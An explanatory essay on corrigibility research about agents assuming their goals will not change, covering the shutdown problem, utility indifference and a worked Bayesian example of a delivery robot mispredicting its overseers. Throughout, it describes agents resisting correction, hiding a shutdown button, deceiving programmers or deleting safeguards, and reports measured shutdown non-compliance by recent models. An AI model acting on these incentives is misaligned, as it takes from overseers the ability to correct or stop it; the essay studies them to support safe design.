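# How an AI agent's belief that its goals will not change makes it mispredict its overseers

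## Why an agent might be made to assume that its goals will stay the same

An AI agent chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its overseers, the people who run it, can usually inspect it, correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and any of these steps may leave it with a different goal or none. A goal-stability assumption is the assumption, held by the agent or built into how it decides, that its present goal will last. Designers have a reason to want this assumption, because an agent that foresees a change of goal may have grounds to obstruct it. But the overseers may still change the goal, in which case the assumption is false, and it can lead the agent to other false beliefs. An agent that is sure its goals will last has to reconcile this with its overseers' power to change them, so it may come to expect that they are satisfied with its goals, that they won't try to change them, or that they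 will fail if they try.

### Beliefs, goals and a rule for choosing

Formal work on the subject uses a simple picture of an agent, which Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an online reference site, lays out in three parts. A world model gives the probability of each outcome for each action the agent could take. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. A choice rule then selects the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities:

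EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a. When researchers write that such an agent "believes" or "expects" something, they are describing these probabilities, not claiming that the agent has an inner life.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers by evening. On the motorway, it will deliver 10 parcels if the road is clear and 2 if there is a jam. Its world model assigns an 80% probability to a clear road and 20% to a jam. On the back roads, it will deliver 7 for certain. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is more than 7, so the robot takes the motorway.

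New information changes the probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the cases with B in which A also holds: P(A and B) / P(B). Bayes' rule is the same definition rearranged:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the traffic radio announces a jam on 90% of the days that have one and, by mistake, on 10% of the days that do not. After an announcement, the probability of a jam is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The expected utility of the motorway drops to about 4.5, so the robot takes the back roads. The announcement also changes the probabilities of things it didn't mention. If accidents cause most jams, an accident is now more likely, and so is an ambulance on the hard shoulder. Conditioning on a proposition means revising every probability in this way, including those of the proposition's causes. These revisions make the rest of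 the world model more accurate if the proposition is true, but can make it less accurate if the proposition is false.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to suppose that a capable AI system would resemble this picture. He appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility, with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. The picture is still an idealization. A trained neural network's goal, to the extent it has one, is a pattern in behaviour that no programmer wrote down, and philosophers dispute whether artificial agents are well described as maximizing goals.

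### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their builders counteract them, including a tendency to protect their own utility functions. His standard example is a chess robot whose utility function counts games won against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes someone trying to change that function so that the robot also plays checkers. The robot predicts that it will play less chess after the change. It scores this outcome with its current utility function, which gives checkers no weight, so the change scores badly and any easy way of blocking it scores better. Being unplugged scores even worse. The argument assumes that the robot has a goal and some foresight, but doesn't require an instinct for survival.

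Knowing what its makers wanted also does not make an agent accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximizes a function U and learns that its programmers had meant to give it another function, U*. The agent judges the switch to U* by U, and so counts it as a loss. It therefore has an incentive to stop the correction, for example by hiding the mismatch from the programmers.

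*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument that an agent will preserve its goals holds for agents that can modify themselves. The agent must anticipate how a modification will affect its later behaviour, and it must judge that behaviour by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early proof that an agent of this kind will not choose to alter its own utility function. The 2016 paper distinguishes a "realistic" way of predicting the future, which takes modifications into account, from an "ignorant" one, which predicts every later action as though the present policy were still choosing it. An agent that plans with the ignorant prediction has no reason to protect its goal or to avoid damaging it by accident. The ignorant prediction is a formal version of the assumption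 that goals will stay the same, although the agents in that paper modify themselves and have no overseers who might modify them.

Omohundro allows for exceptions: a system short of money might accept payment to take on a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. In both cases the system still judges the change by its present goals, and by those goals a partial loss is better than a total one.

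*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises the deeper objection that an agent that drops its goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unfulfilled, the agent no longer holds it. In a test case from the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. On the paper's account, she does nothing irrational by leaving the button alone. A critic answers that she is irrational at the moment of deciding, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to painting the wall blue.

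Another participant put the difference into symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's values now and Vₜ its values at time t. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V₀ over all future states will protect its goal, but one that maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ will not, and would gain by switching to values that are very easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the paper targets only the claim that instrumental rationality alone requires goal preservation, and that an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons. That seems to settle most of the disagreement, because the argument for goal preservation covers agents that judge the future by their present values, as the delivery robot and the chess robot both do.

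*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, which could include respect for human preferences. Showing that self-preservation serves one of these goals does not show that it serves the whole set. The incentive to resist may therefore be outweighed by other considerations. How often it prevails depends on what the agent's goals are and how much weight each has, which the general argument does not specify.

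### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. Because this is a lot to formalize at once, they study a small model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts again. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to cause or prevent the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its ordinary work well.

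The difficulty is balancing the agent's incentives. If the agent expects more utility with the button unpressed, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it expects more from shutdown, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Thorstad reviews a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that generalizes this. Under six assumptions about rational preference, an agent that prefers what follows an unpressed button to what follows a pressed one will reliably choose to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. One assumption is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such, and Thorstad notes that some natural ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion reject this assumption.

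Soares and colleagues describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction". Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that shutting an agent down amounts to giving it a new goal, to shut down at once, and that changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. In Arbital's version of the problem, a switch moves an agent from one utility function to another, and shutdown is the case in which the new function rewards the agent for suspending itself. Results about shutdown buttons therefore bear on goal change in general. The incentive to resist can be even stronger when the new goal is something other than shutdown. In an example of Omohundro's, an arsonist reprograms a book-loving agent to burn books, which is worse by the agent's original goal than being switched off and no longer protecting them.

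Current systems mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven recent models a tool for checking that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions drawn from real developers' work. The least compliant model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7% of cases on the command-line tasks and 47.5% in a smaller run without the checking tool. Between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request, roughly as one would expect from the goal-preservation argument. But many others treated the request as suspicious or gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish what drove the behaviour.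 These results are weak evidence about the argument, which concerns what a capable planner would gain by resisting.

### What the assumption is for

The incentive to resist has a simple form. Let p be the probability, in the agent's world model, that its overseers will change its goal if it does nothing. Let L be the loss from that change as its present utility function measures it, and let c be the cost of an action that would certainly block the change. Blocking then gains the agent

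p × L − c

and it pays whenever p is greater than c / L. For an agent with ambitious goals L may be enormous, so even a slight chance of correction can justify resistance.

A designer could try to raise c by penalizing deception and sabotage. Soares and colleagues think this is a poor foundation, because the penalty leaves the incentive to deceive in place and rewards the agent for finding methods that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. A designer could also try to shrink L. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. They recommend making the agent uncertain about its objective, so that it treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what is worth doing. Soares and colleagues object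 that only the right kind of uncertainty helps. An agent told to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them.

The goal-stability assumption works by lowering p. If p is zero, the agent's gain from blocking is −c, so no loss, however large, can make blocking worthwhile. An agent that expects no change sees nothing to resist, so it has no reason to deceive its overseers about its goals or to search for the loopholes that penalties encourage agents to find. This holds even for an agent that is certain its present goal is the right one, since that certainty leads to resistance only if the agent also thinks someone might take the goal away.

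Designers can make an agent act as if its goals will stay the same without making it literally believe this. Utility indifference is a scheme that adjusts the agent's payoffs so that it gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely. The agent then chooses as if the shutdown button will never be pressed, though its world model can still assign the true probability to a press. Some learning methods already contain a version of the assumption. Arbital's example is Q-learning, a standard technique in which an agent values each situation by the best action available there. The agent assumes it will always be free to take that action, so an interruption does not lower its estimate of the situation's value. Hudson builds the idea into his definition of a corrigible goal, which is one under which the best actions would be the same if the goal were guaranteed to persist.

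### A belief about oneself that is also about other people

In the cases that matter here, an agent's goal changes because people change it. Hudson lists three reasons for doing so: the developers specified the goal badly, the agent generalized wrongly from its training once it met new conditions, or the developers' own preferences changed. The overseers must want the change, try to make it, and succeed. If an agent is certain that its goal will stay the same, and its beliefs are consistent, it must therefore believe that at least one of these steps will fail. So p, the probability that the goal changes, is largely a forecast of what people will do, even though it looks like a fact about the agent. Setting p to zero to remove an incentive also changes that forecast, unless the design separates the two.

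An agent's assumption that its goals will stay the same does no harm when it is correct. Suppose a company deploys an agent whose goal is to write answers that users approve of, reviews its work, finds no problems and has no plan to change it. The agent is then right that its goal will last, and if it concludes that the company is satisfied, it is right about that too. It may be more confident than its evidence warrants, but it will not be surprised. Now suppose the reviewers find that the agent flatters people, which Hudson mentions as an actual reason for correcting a deployed system, and decide to retrain it. The agent still believes its goal will last and still has no motive to resist, but it is wrong about its own future. It may also be wrong about whether the reviewers are satisfied, what they will do next week and whether their attempt to retrain it will work.

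The discussion below covers only cases where the agent's belief that its goals will stay the same is false. A designer can't dismiss these cases as bad luck, because the designer has to build in the assumption before anyone knows whether the goal will need correcting, and the assumption is false exactly when the overseers later correct the goal.

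## Believing that goals are fixed, and acting as if they were

An agent's false assumption that its goals are stable misleads it in different ways depending on where the designer puts the assumption. If the designer sets the probability of a goal change to zero, or close to it, in the world model, the agent has a literal false belief. The designer can instead leave the world model alone and adjust the payoffs, as in utility indifference. The designer can also use a planning rule that leaves out goal changes when predicting an action's results, as in the "ignorant" prediction of Everitt and colleagues.

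### Shifting the utility of one outcome

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which shares its title with Arbital's article, starts with an AI whose makers don't fully understand its motives. Someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. This does little to restrain a very capable AI, which would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. The makers can't set the two values equal by hand, because they would need to know how much the AI values defection. If they knew that, they would set it to zero. Armstrong's method makes the values equal without anyone knowing them.

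Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if X = 1 and does nothing if X = 0. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, let E₁ be the worlds where X = 1 and E₀ the worlds where X = 0, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the average utilities of the two sets, weighted by probability. The agent's old utility function u becomes a new one, v:

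v(ω) = u(ω) if X = 0

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also its average over E₀. Suppose a random device may switch off the delivery robot at noon. After a given morning, the robot delivers 4 parcels on average if the device switches it off and 10 if not. The new function v adds 6 to every world with a switch-off, so a switch-off day with 5 parcels counts as 11 and one with 3 counts as 9. The average is then 10 whether or not the device switches the robot off.

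If p is the probability that X = 1, the expected value of v for the group is

p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀)

and p has dropped out. Armstrong proves the general result: before X happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever p is. That includes p = 0. The robot therefore plans its morning exactly as it would if it were certain of working all day, even if its world model puts the chance of a switch-off at 99%.

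Armstrong gives two reasons for making X something like a quantum measurement. X's probability then stays constant whatever the agent learns beforehand, and this choice of X also keeps the calculation from breaking down. If the agent worked out before X that X = 0 was impossible, U(E₀) would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero. An agent can act as if it will never be switched off only while its world model gives that outcome a nonzero probability.

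### Correcting for a button that people press

A shutdown button differs from a quantum measurement because people decide whether to press it, and the agent can influence them. Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's technique to this case. Write a₁ for their agent's action before it observes the button and a₂ for its action afterwards. The agent has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They combine the two like this:

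U = U_N if no one presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone does

The correction term f(a₁) is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

where E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the utility that the agent expects from normal work after a₁, given that no one presses the button. The first part of f pays the agent for what it would have achieved with the button unpressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part takes away what it expects to gain from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a fixed number by the time the agent chooses a₂, and it can't affect that choice. After a press the agent just maximizes U_S, which means that it shuts down.

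To see what the agent does before it observes the button, let q be the probability of a press after a₁. The expected utility of a₁ is

E[U; a₁] = (1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + q × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

Substituting the definition of f cancels the U_S terms, and the bracket becomes E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The same quantity now appears twice, with weights that add up to 1, so

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

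The core of the paper's Theorem 4 is that the agent picks whichever first action does best at normal work given that no one presses the button, and won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely. Theorem 5 follows directly. A second agent that cares only about U_N and is convinced that no one will press the button ranks its first actions by the same quantity, so the two agents choose the same one.

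Suppose a robot will deliver 10 parcels unless someone presses its shutdown button, which has a 30% chance of happening. Hiding the button takes the time of one delivery and cuts that chance to 1%. A shutdown is worth 1. Without the correction term, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and hiding it is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92, so the robot hides it. With the correction term, leaving it alone is worth 10 and hiding it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone, even though its world model still gives a 30% chance of a press.

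The agent gets this result by conditioning on the button not being pressed, which can mislead it when its own actions affect whether the button is pressed. For instance, Soares and colleagues show that the agent may gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck.

### Effective disbelief

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say that an agent has effective disbelief in an event if it behaves as though the event could never happen. They illustrate this with bets on a coin. An agent certain that the coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. It would accept a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, because it expects to win. An agent that thinks the coin is fair, but whose reward is fixed at a constant whenever the coin lands heads, would accept the same bet. The loss can't change its reward, so only the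 chance of winning affects its decision.

The same holds for whole plans. Let Z be the event that the agent is to disregard, R its reward and π its policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in any situation. An agent that truly disbelieves in Z discards every history in which Z happens and averages its reward over the rest:

V(no Z) = Σ R(h) × P(h | π) / Σ P(h | π), summed over the histories h without Z

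An agent with accurate probabilities, which receives c if Z happens and R if it doesn't, gives the policy the value

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V(no Z)

If no policy can change P(Z), the first term is a constant and the second is V(no Z) multiplied by a constant. Both agents then rank policies in the same order and choose the same one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the proof fails without this condition. With c = 0, the robot that could hide the button would value leaving it alone at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and hiding it at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, so it would hide the button. If c were 20, it would try to get the button pressed. A robot that truly believed the button would not be pressed would do neither. An overseer's decision to change an agent's goal is usually riggable, since it depends on how the agent behaves. A designer who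 wants effective disbelief in a goal change therefore has to let something like a lottery decide whether the goal changes, or recompute the payoff for each action, as f(a₁) does. Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer a method for riggable events, which they call the causal counterfactual.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's running example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar and serves anyone wearing one. It can judge age by appearance, which is right two times in three, or ask for ID, which lowers its reward. A human checks 1% of the people it has wrongly given or refused a wristband, corrects the mistake and penalizes the robot. When its reward covers both jobs, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it an average reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50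 for judging honestly by appearance. Armstrong and O'Rourke then let the reward count only in histories where a human checks. The robot now behaves as if a human would check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough, although it still knows that checks are rare.

Armstrong suggests a use for this in *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*. A module inside an AI predicts whether the world's stock markets will keep functioning under the AI's plans, and turns the AI off if they won't. A badly motivated AI that took the module into account would keep the markets going to avoid being turned off. If it acted as if the module had no effect, it would not take this precaution, and the module would catch it. Armstrong added a note that when he writes of an AI "believing" something false, he means that utility indifference makes it act as if it believed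 this, "without actually giving the AI false beliefs".

### A change of reward that the agent does not plan for

Overseers may sometimes want an agent to continue with a different goal instead of shutting down. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict this creates. An agent that will learn new values later still follows its current ones, so it has a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "seamless transition" as a remedy. The agent pursues one reward, R, until a time t, including by making long-term plans, and then switches to another reward, R′. Until the switch, it acts as if it didn't expect the change.

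The method works by compensation. In an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong explains it with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can make up the difference by giving the malaria charity £9 a day. The donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity, so the donor neither gains nor loses by switching.

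For an artificial agent the designer can pay in reward. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected to earn by R from that point on, and V(R′) is what it now expects to earn by R′. Seen from before the switch, the agent's future is worth V(R′) + C, which is just V*(R). It therefore does whatever is best for R, exactly as if R were going to last. Anything it did in advance to raise V(R′) would lower C by the same amount. After the switch C is in the past and the agent maximizes R′. At the venue, a robot that changes from the door job's reward to the bar job's reward in this way gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves whoever has one.

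C has to subtract the agent's expected value as measured by the new reward. Armstrong first tried measuring that value by the old reward. Suppose the new utility function were the old one with 10 added to every outcome, which would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Under Armstrong's first version, the agent would still give up as much as 10 to get the change. If 10 were subtracted instead, the agent would resist the change.

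Compensation has some weaknesses as a safeguard. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting C from its own code, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest making C slightly more generous. The designer also has to calculate C using the agent's own probabilities, because a correction based on someone else's estimates would leave the agent with a reason to favour one side.

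### The objection that nothing has changed

Armstrong prefers adjusted payoffs because he thinks giving an AI false beliefs is dangerous, but his own mathematics makes the two hard to tell apart. In *Utility vs Probability*, he shows that a designer can reproduce any change in the odds of an event by rescaling utilities, as long as the agent can't affect the event. The delivery robot, for example, can't affect traffic jams. By motorway it delivers 3 more parcels than by the back roads when the road is clear, and 5 fewer in a jam. The chance of a jam is 20%, so the motorway's expected advantage is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 parcels. If a designer triples the odds of a jam, the probability rises to 3/7 and the advantage becomes −3/7. If the designer instead makes parcels count three times as much on days with a jam, the advantage is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15 = −0.6. The robot takes the back roads in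 both cases, and an observer couldn't tell from its choice whether it now thinks jams are more likely or cares more about parcels on days with a jam. Effective disbelief is the extreme case, in which the designer multiplies the utilities by zero either when the event happens or when it doesn't.

A commenter on the post asked how one method could be dangerous and the other safe if they give "100% identical results". The commenter wanted a single case in which the two lead to different outcomes, and suggested that otherwise Armstrong was only obscuring the problem. Armstrong at first conceded that he preferred changing utilities mainly because every proposal he had heard for false beliefs seemed to fail. He then argued, more convincingly, that a designer who changes one probability has to keep all the related ones consistent with it, whereas a change of utilities is consistent automatically.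 A further reply largely answered this by pointing out that the normal way to make X more probable is to multiply the probability of every world where X is true by the same factor, which keeps everything consistent and exactly matches Armstrong's procedure for utilities.

The same dispute arose in the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*. A commenter argued that the scheme amounts to giving the AI a prior probability of 99.99999% that each change of values won't happen, and that the AI would therefore draw "all of the same implausible inferences." Armstrong replied that the agent "has no incorrect beliefs about the world." He wrote that it knows the change is likely but can't gain anything by using that knowledge.

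Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent believes its goals are fixed or only acts as if they were. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* observes that one can mix the part of an agent's preferences that looks like belief with the part that looks like value until it is no longer clear which is which. *Should you go with your best guess?*, by contrast, separates a person's beliefs from the odds at which they would bet, and from the probabilities an observer could use to make sense of their choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that such probabilities exist for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, but they "need not correspond to your beliefs". The distinction is even clearer for an agent with a separate world model, because its designers may be able to look at the probabilities in that model directly.

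### Asking for a forecast

If overseers could read the delivery robot's world model, they would find a 30% chance of a press in the robot with adjusted payoffs and 0% in the robot with the literal belief. Asking the robot is less reliable, because answering is also an action. Suppose U_N includes a penalty for bad forecasts, equal to the squared difference between the robot's answer and what happens (1 for a press, 0 for none). With ordinary payoffs, a robot that assigns a press a 30% chance does best by answering 0.3. With the correction term, only the worlds without a press affect its choice, and in those worlds the best answer is 0. It therefore gives the same false forecast as the robot with the literal belief, for the same reason that it would bet against a press at any odds.

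Overseers can therefore get the accurate forecast only if they can inspect the world model, or if some part of the system reports on it without being governed by the adjusted payoffs. Armstrong is right that the agent has no incorrect beliefs in the designs he describes, but this doesn't help overseers who see only the agent's chosen answers. Language models have no labelled world model to inspect, so even finding out what they believe is difficult. According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief.

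### Taking in contrary evidence

Suppose the robot finds an entry in its overseers' calendar: "Thursday: retrain delivery robot." If its world model gives retraining a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero and the robot has to explain the entry some other way. Armstrong's *JFK was not assassinated* follows such an agent over a longer period. This agent has a prior probability of zero that anyone ever assassinated President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home. After the shooting, it concludes that the films are fake and the witnesses deluded, and expects someone to confess to the hoax. When no one does, it infers a very thorough conspiracy and starts to expect new evidence to fit the official story. If it investigates for long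 enough, it may decide that the explanation is a single miracle that left no physical trace. By then its forecasts are almost the same as anyone else's, although it still denies the assassination.

That recovery offers little reassurance about goal changes. The agent in the example has years to study an event that is already over, but an agent that wrongly expects to keep its goal makes its worst predictions before the change, while it is still acting on them.

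Evidence can raise a very small probability, but not a probability of zero. On the commenter's figure of 99.99999%, the prior odds of a change are about one in ten million. Evidence that is a billion times more likely if the change is coming than if it isn't would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. The agent would then expect to lose its goal and have the usual reason to resist, so the false belief would no longer give any protection. This supports Armstrong's worry that false beliefs may not be stable. It is also the kind of case the objector asked for, since evidence doesn't undo adjusted payoffs.

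An agent with the correction term f(a₁) believes the calendar entry. Its world model may raise the chance of a press from 30% to 95%, but it still chooses its first action as if there will be no press. When the press comes, it shuts down. Theorem 5 matches it with an agent that truly believes the button will not be pressed, but only until the press, because that believer cares only about U_N and would try to keep working. A believer with the same shutdown goal might be a fairer comparison. In the model of Soares and colleagues, such an agent would also shut down, since it observes the press directly. A robot that assigned the press a prior of zero and had to infer it from a camera or a radio signal would never shut down.

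### Where the false predictions are

If an agent literally believes that its goal will not change, the false predictions are in its world model itself. The agent assigns too low a probability to a change of its goal and, if its probabilities are consistent, to anything that would lead to one. Every part of the system that uses the world model will share the error, including parts unrelated to protecting the goal, such as a scheduler that books the robot's deliveries for next week.

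With adjusted payoffs, the agent's world model can be right about all of this, but the agent still behaves as if it had made the false predictions. It chooses what would be best if no one pressed the button, and so acts as if the world were the way it would most likely be in that case. How much this distorts its behaviour depends on what decides whether the button is pressed. If a quantum measurement decides it, the absence of a press implies nothing about the past or about anyone's opinion. Armstrong relies on this in *JFK was not assassinated*. He wants an AI to act as if no one will read its message, without also acting as if something else about the present were strange, so he has the message sent through a noisy channel that might erase it. But overseers who review an agent's work and decide whether to correct it press the button for reasons, so an agent that acts as if they won't press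 it also acts as if some of those reasons were absent.

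## How the assumption changes what the agent expects of its overseers

Overseers usually change an agent's goal only after they find a fault in its work, decide to revise the goal and attempt the revision. Each step makes the next more likely, so an agent's belief about whether its goal will change also affects its beliefs about the earlier steps. An agent that is wrongly certain its goal will last may misjudge what its overseers think of its work, whether they intend to revise its goal, or whether they are able to. Which of these it misjudges depends on how probable each step was to begin with and on what the agent learns later.

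### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot's goal counts the parcels it delivers but ignores their condition, so the robot leaves them out in the rain. Its overseers will review its work this week. The numbers below are invented for illustration. An accurate world model gives these probabilities:

P(fault found) = 0.6

P(attempt | fault found) = 0.9

P(attempt | no fault found) = 0.05

P(success | attempt) = 0.95

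The 0.05 allows for overseers who revise the goal for some other reason, such as a change in what they want. To keep the example small, assume that the goal can change only through a successful attempt, and that an attempt is equally likely to succeed with or without a fault. Then

P(attempt) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

P(change) = 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.532

So the goal is slightly more likely to change than not. Now suppose the designer makes the robot certain that it won't change, and the robot conditions on this. The goal can survive the week in three ways:

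- The overseers find no fault and attempt nothing: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.
- They find a fault but attempt nothing: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
- They make an attempt and it fails: 0.56 × 0.05 = 0.028.

These add up to 0.468, the probability of no change, so the robot's probability of an attempt becomes

P(attempt | no change) = 0.028 / 0.468 ≈ 0.060

The cases with a fault are the 0.06 in which the overseers hold back and the 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027 in which they act on the fault and fail. So

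P(fault found | no change) = 0.087 / 0.468 ≈ 0.186

Before the robot assumed that its goals would not change, it expected its overseers to find a fault and try to correct it. With the assumption, it puts the chance of a fault below one in five and the chance of an attempted correction at about one in seventeen, though it has seen no new evidence about the overseers. It reasons correctly from the assumption, and its estimates are wrong only because the assumption is false.

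### How the error moves as evidence arrives

Suppose the robot now reads the review and learns that its overseers have found a fault. It is still certain that its goal will last, so it considers only two cases, overseers who hold back (weighted 0.06) and overseers who try to change the goal and fail (weighted 0.027). It therefore gives an attempt a probability of 0.027 / 0.087, or about 0.31, when the accurate figure is 0.9. The robot now knows that its overseers are dissatisfied, but it wrongly expects them to put up with wet parcels.

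The next day an engineer starts a retraining session. If the robot had not read the review, it could infer the fault from the session alone. Of the 0.028 probability it assigns to failed attempts, 0.027 is for attempts that follow a fault, so it puts the probability of a fault at 0.027 / 0.028, or about 0.964. An accurate world model gives the same answer, 0.54 / 0.56. The robot is now right that its overseers are dissatisfied and mean to change its goal, but it is certain that they will fail, when they have a 95% chance of success.

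Each piece of evidence has corrected one of the robot's beliefs and moved the error to its belief about the next step. The error has also grown. Before the review, the robot's probability of a fault was too low by about 0.41. Once the session starts, its probability of success is too low by 0.95. The robot also needs an explanation for the failure it expects, such as a power cut, a software bug or an engineer who has opened the wrong file, so the mistake can spread from its beliefs about people to its beliefs about machines.

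### Which belief gives way

Conditioning on no change leaves the relative odds of the three ways to survive as they were, so the way that was most probable beforehand gets most of the robot's belief. In the example, "no fault and no attempt" gets 81%, "a fault but no attempt" gets 13% and "a failed attempt" gets 6%. The robot mainly revises its belief that its overseers would find a fault, because it was only 60% sure of that, but 90% sure that they would act on one and 95% sure that an attempt would succeed.

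Other starting beliefs lead to a different error. Suppose customers have complained so loudly that the robot gives the fault a probability of 98%. The three ways to survive then have prior probabilities of 1.9%, 9.8% and about 4.4%, which become 12%, 61% and 27% after conditioning. The robot will most likely conclude that its overseers know about the fault and will let it pass. If it also knows that they act on 99% of the faults they find, a failed attempt becomes the most probable explanation, at 63%.

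The more openly overseers criticize an agent, and the more reliably they act on their criticism, the harder it is for the agent to believe that they are satisfied or will do nothing. If it still believes that its goal will last, it has to conclude that they can't change it.

The agent in *JFK was not assassinated* is certain that Kennedy was not assassinated, so it blames a conspiracy for the evidence before it considers a miracle. It also has to treat rival conspiracy theories as decoys, because they all agree that someone shot the president. In the same way, an agent certain that its goals will not change would have to treat an engineer's announcement that retraining has worked as an error or a bluff.

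### Certainty and high confidence

Statisticians have a name for the advice to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* traces it to a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." A designer could follow this advice by making the robot 99% sure that its goal will last. Conditioning doesn't quite fit this case, because it treats the new proposition as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a generalization by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is less than certain. It gives every proposition X a weighted average of two conditional probabilities:

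new P(X) = 0.99 × P(X | no change) + 0.01 × P(X | change)

A change requires an attempt, so P(attempt | change) is 1. P(fault found | change) is 0.964, since a fault lies behind that share of attempts. The robot's new probabilities are therefore

P(attempt) = 0.99 × 0.060 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.069

P(fault found) = 0.99 × 0.186 + 0.01 × 0.964 ≈ 0.194

When the robot was certain that its goals would not change, it gave an attempt a probability of 0.060 and a fault 0.186. Lowering its confidence to 99% hardly improves these predictions, because a weight of 1% can't move any probability by more than one percentage point. Even at 90% confidence, the robot would give an attempt only about 0.15 and a fault about 0.26.

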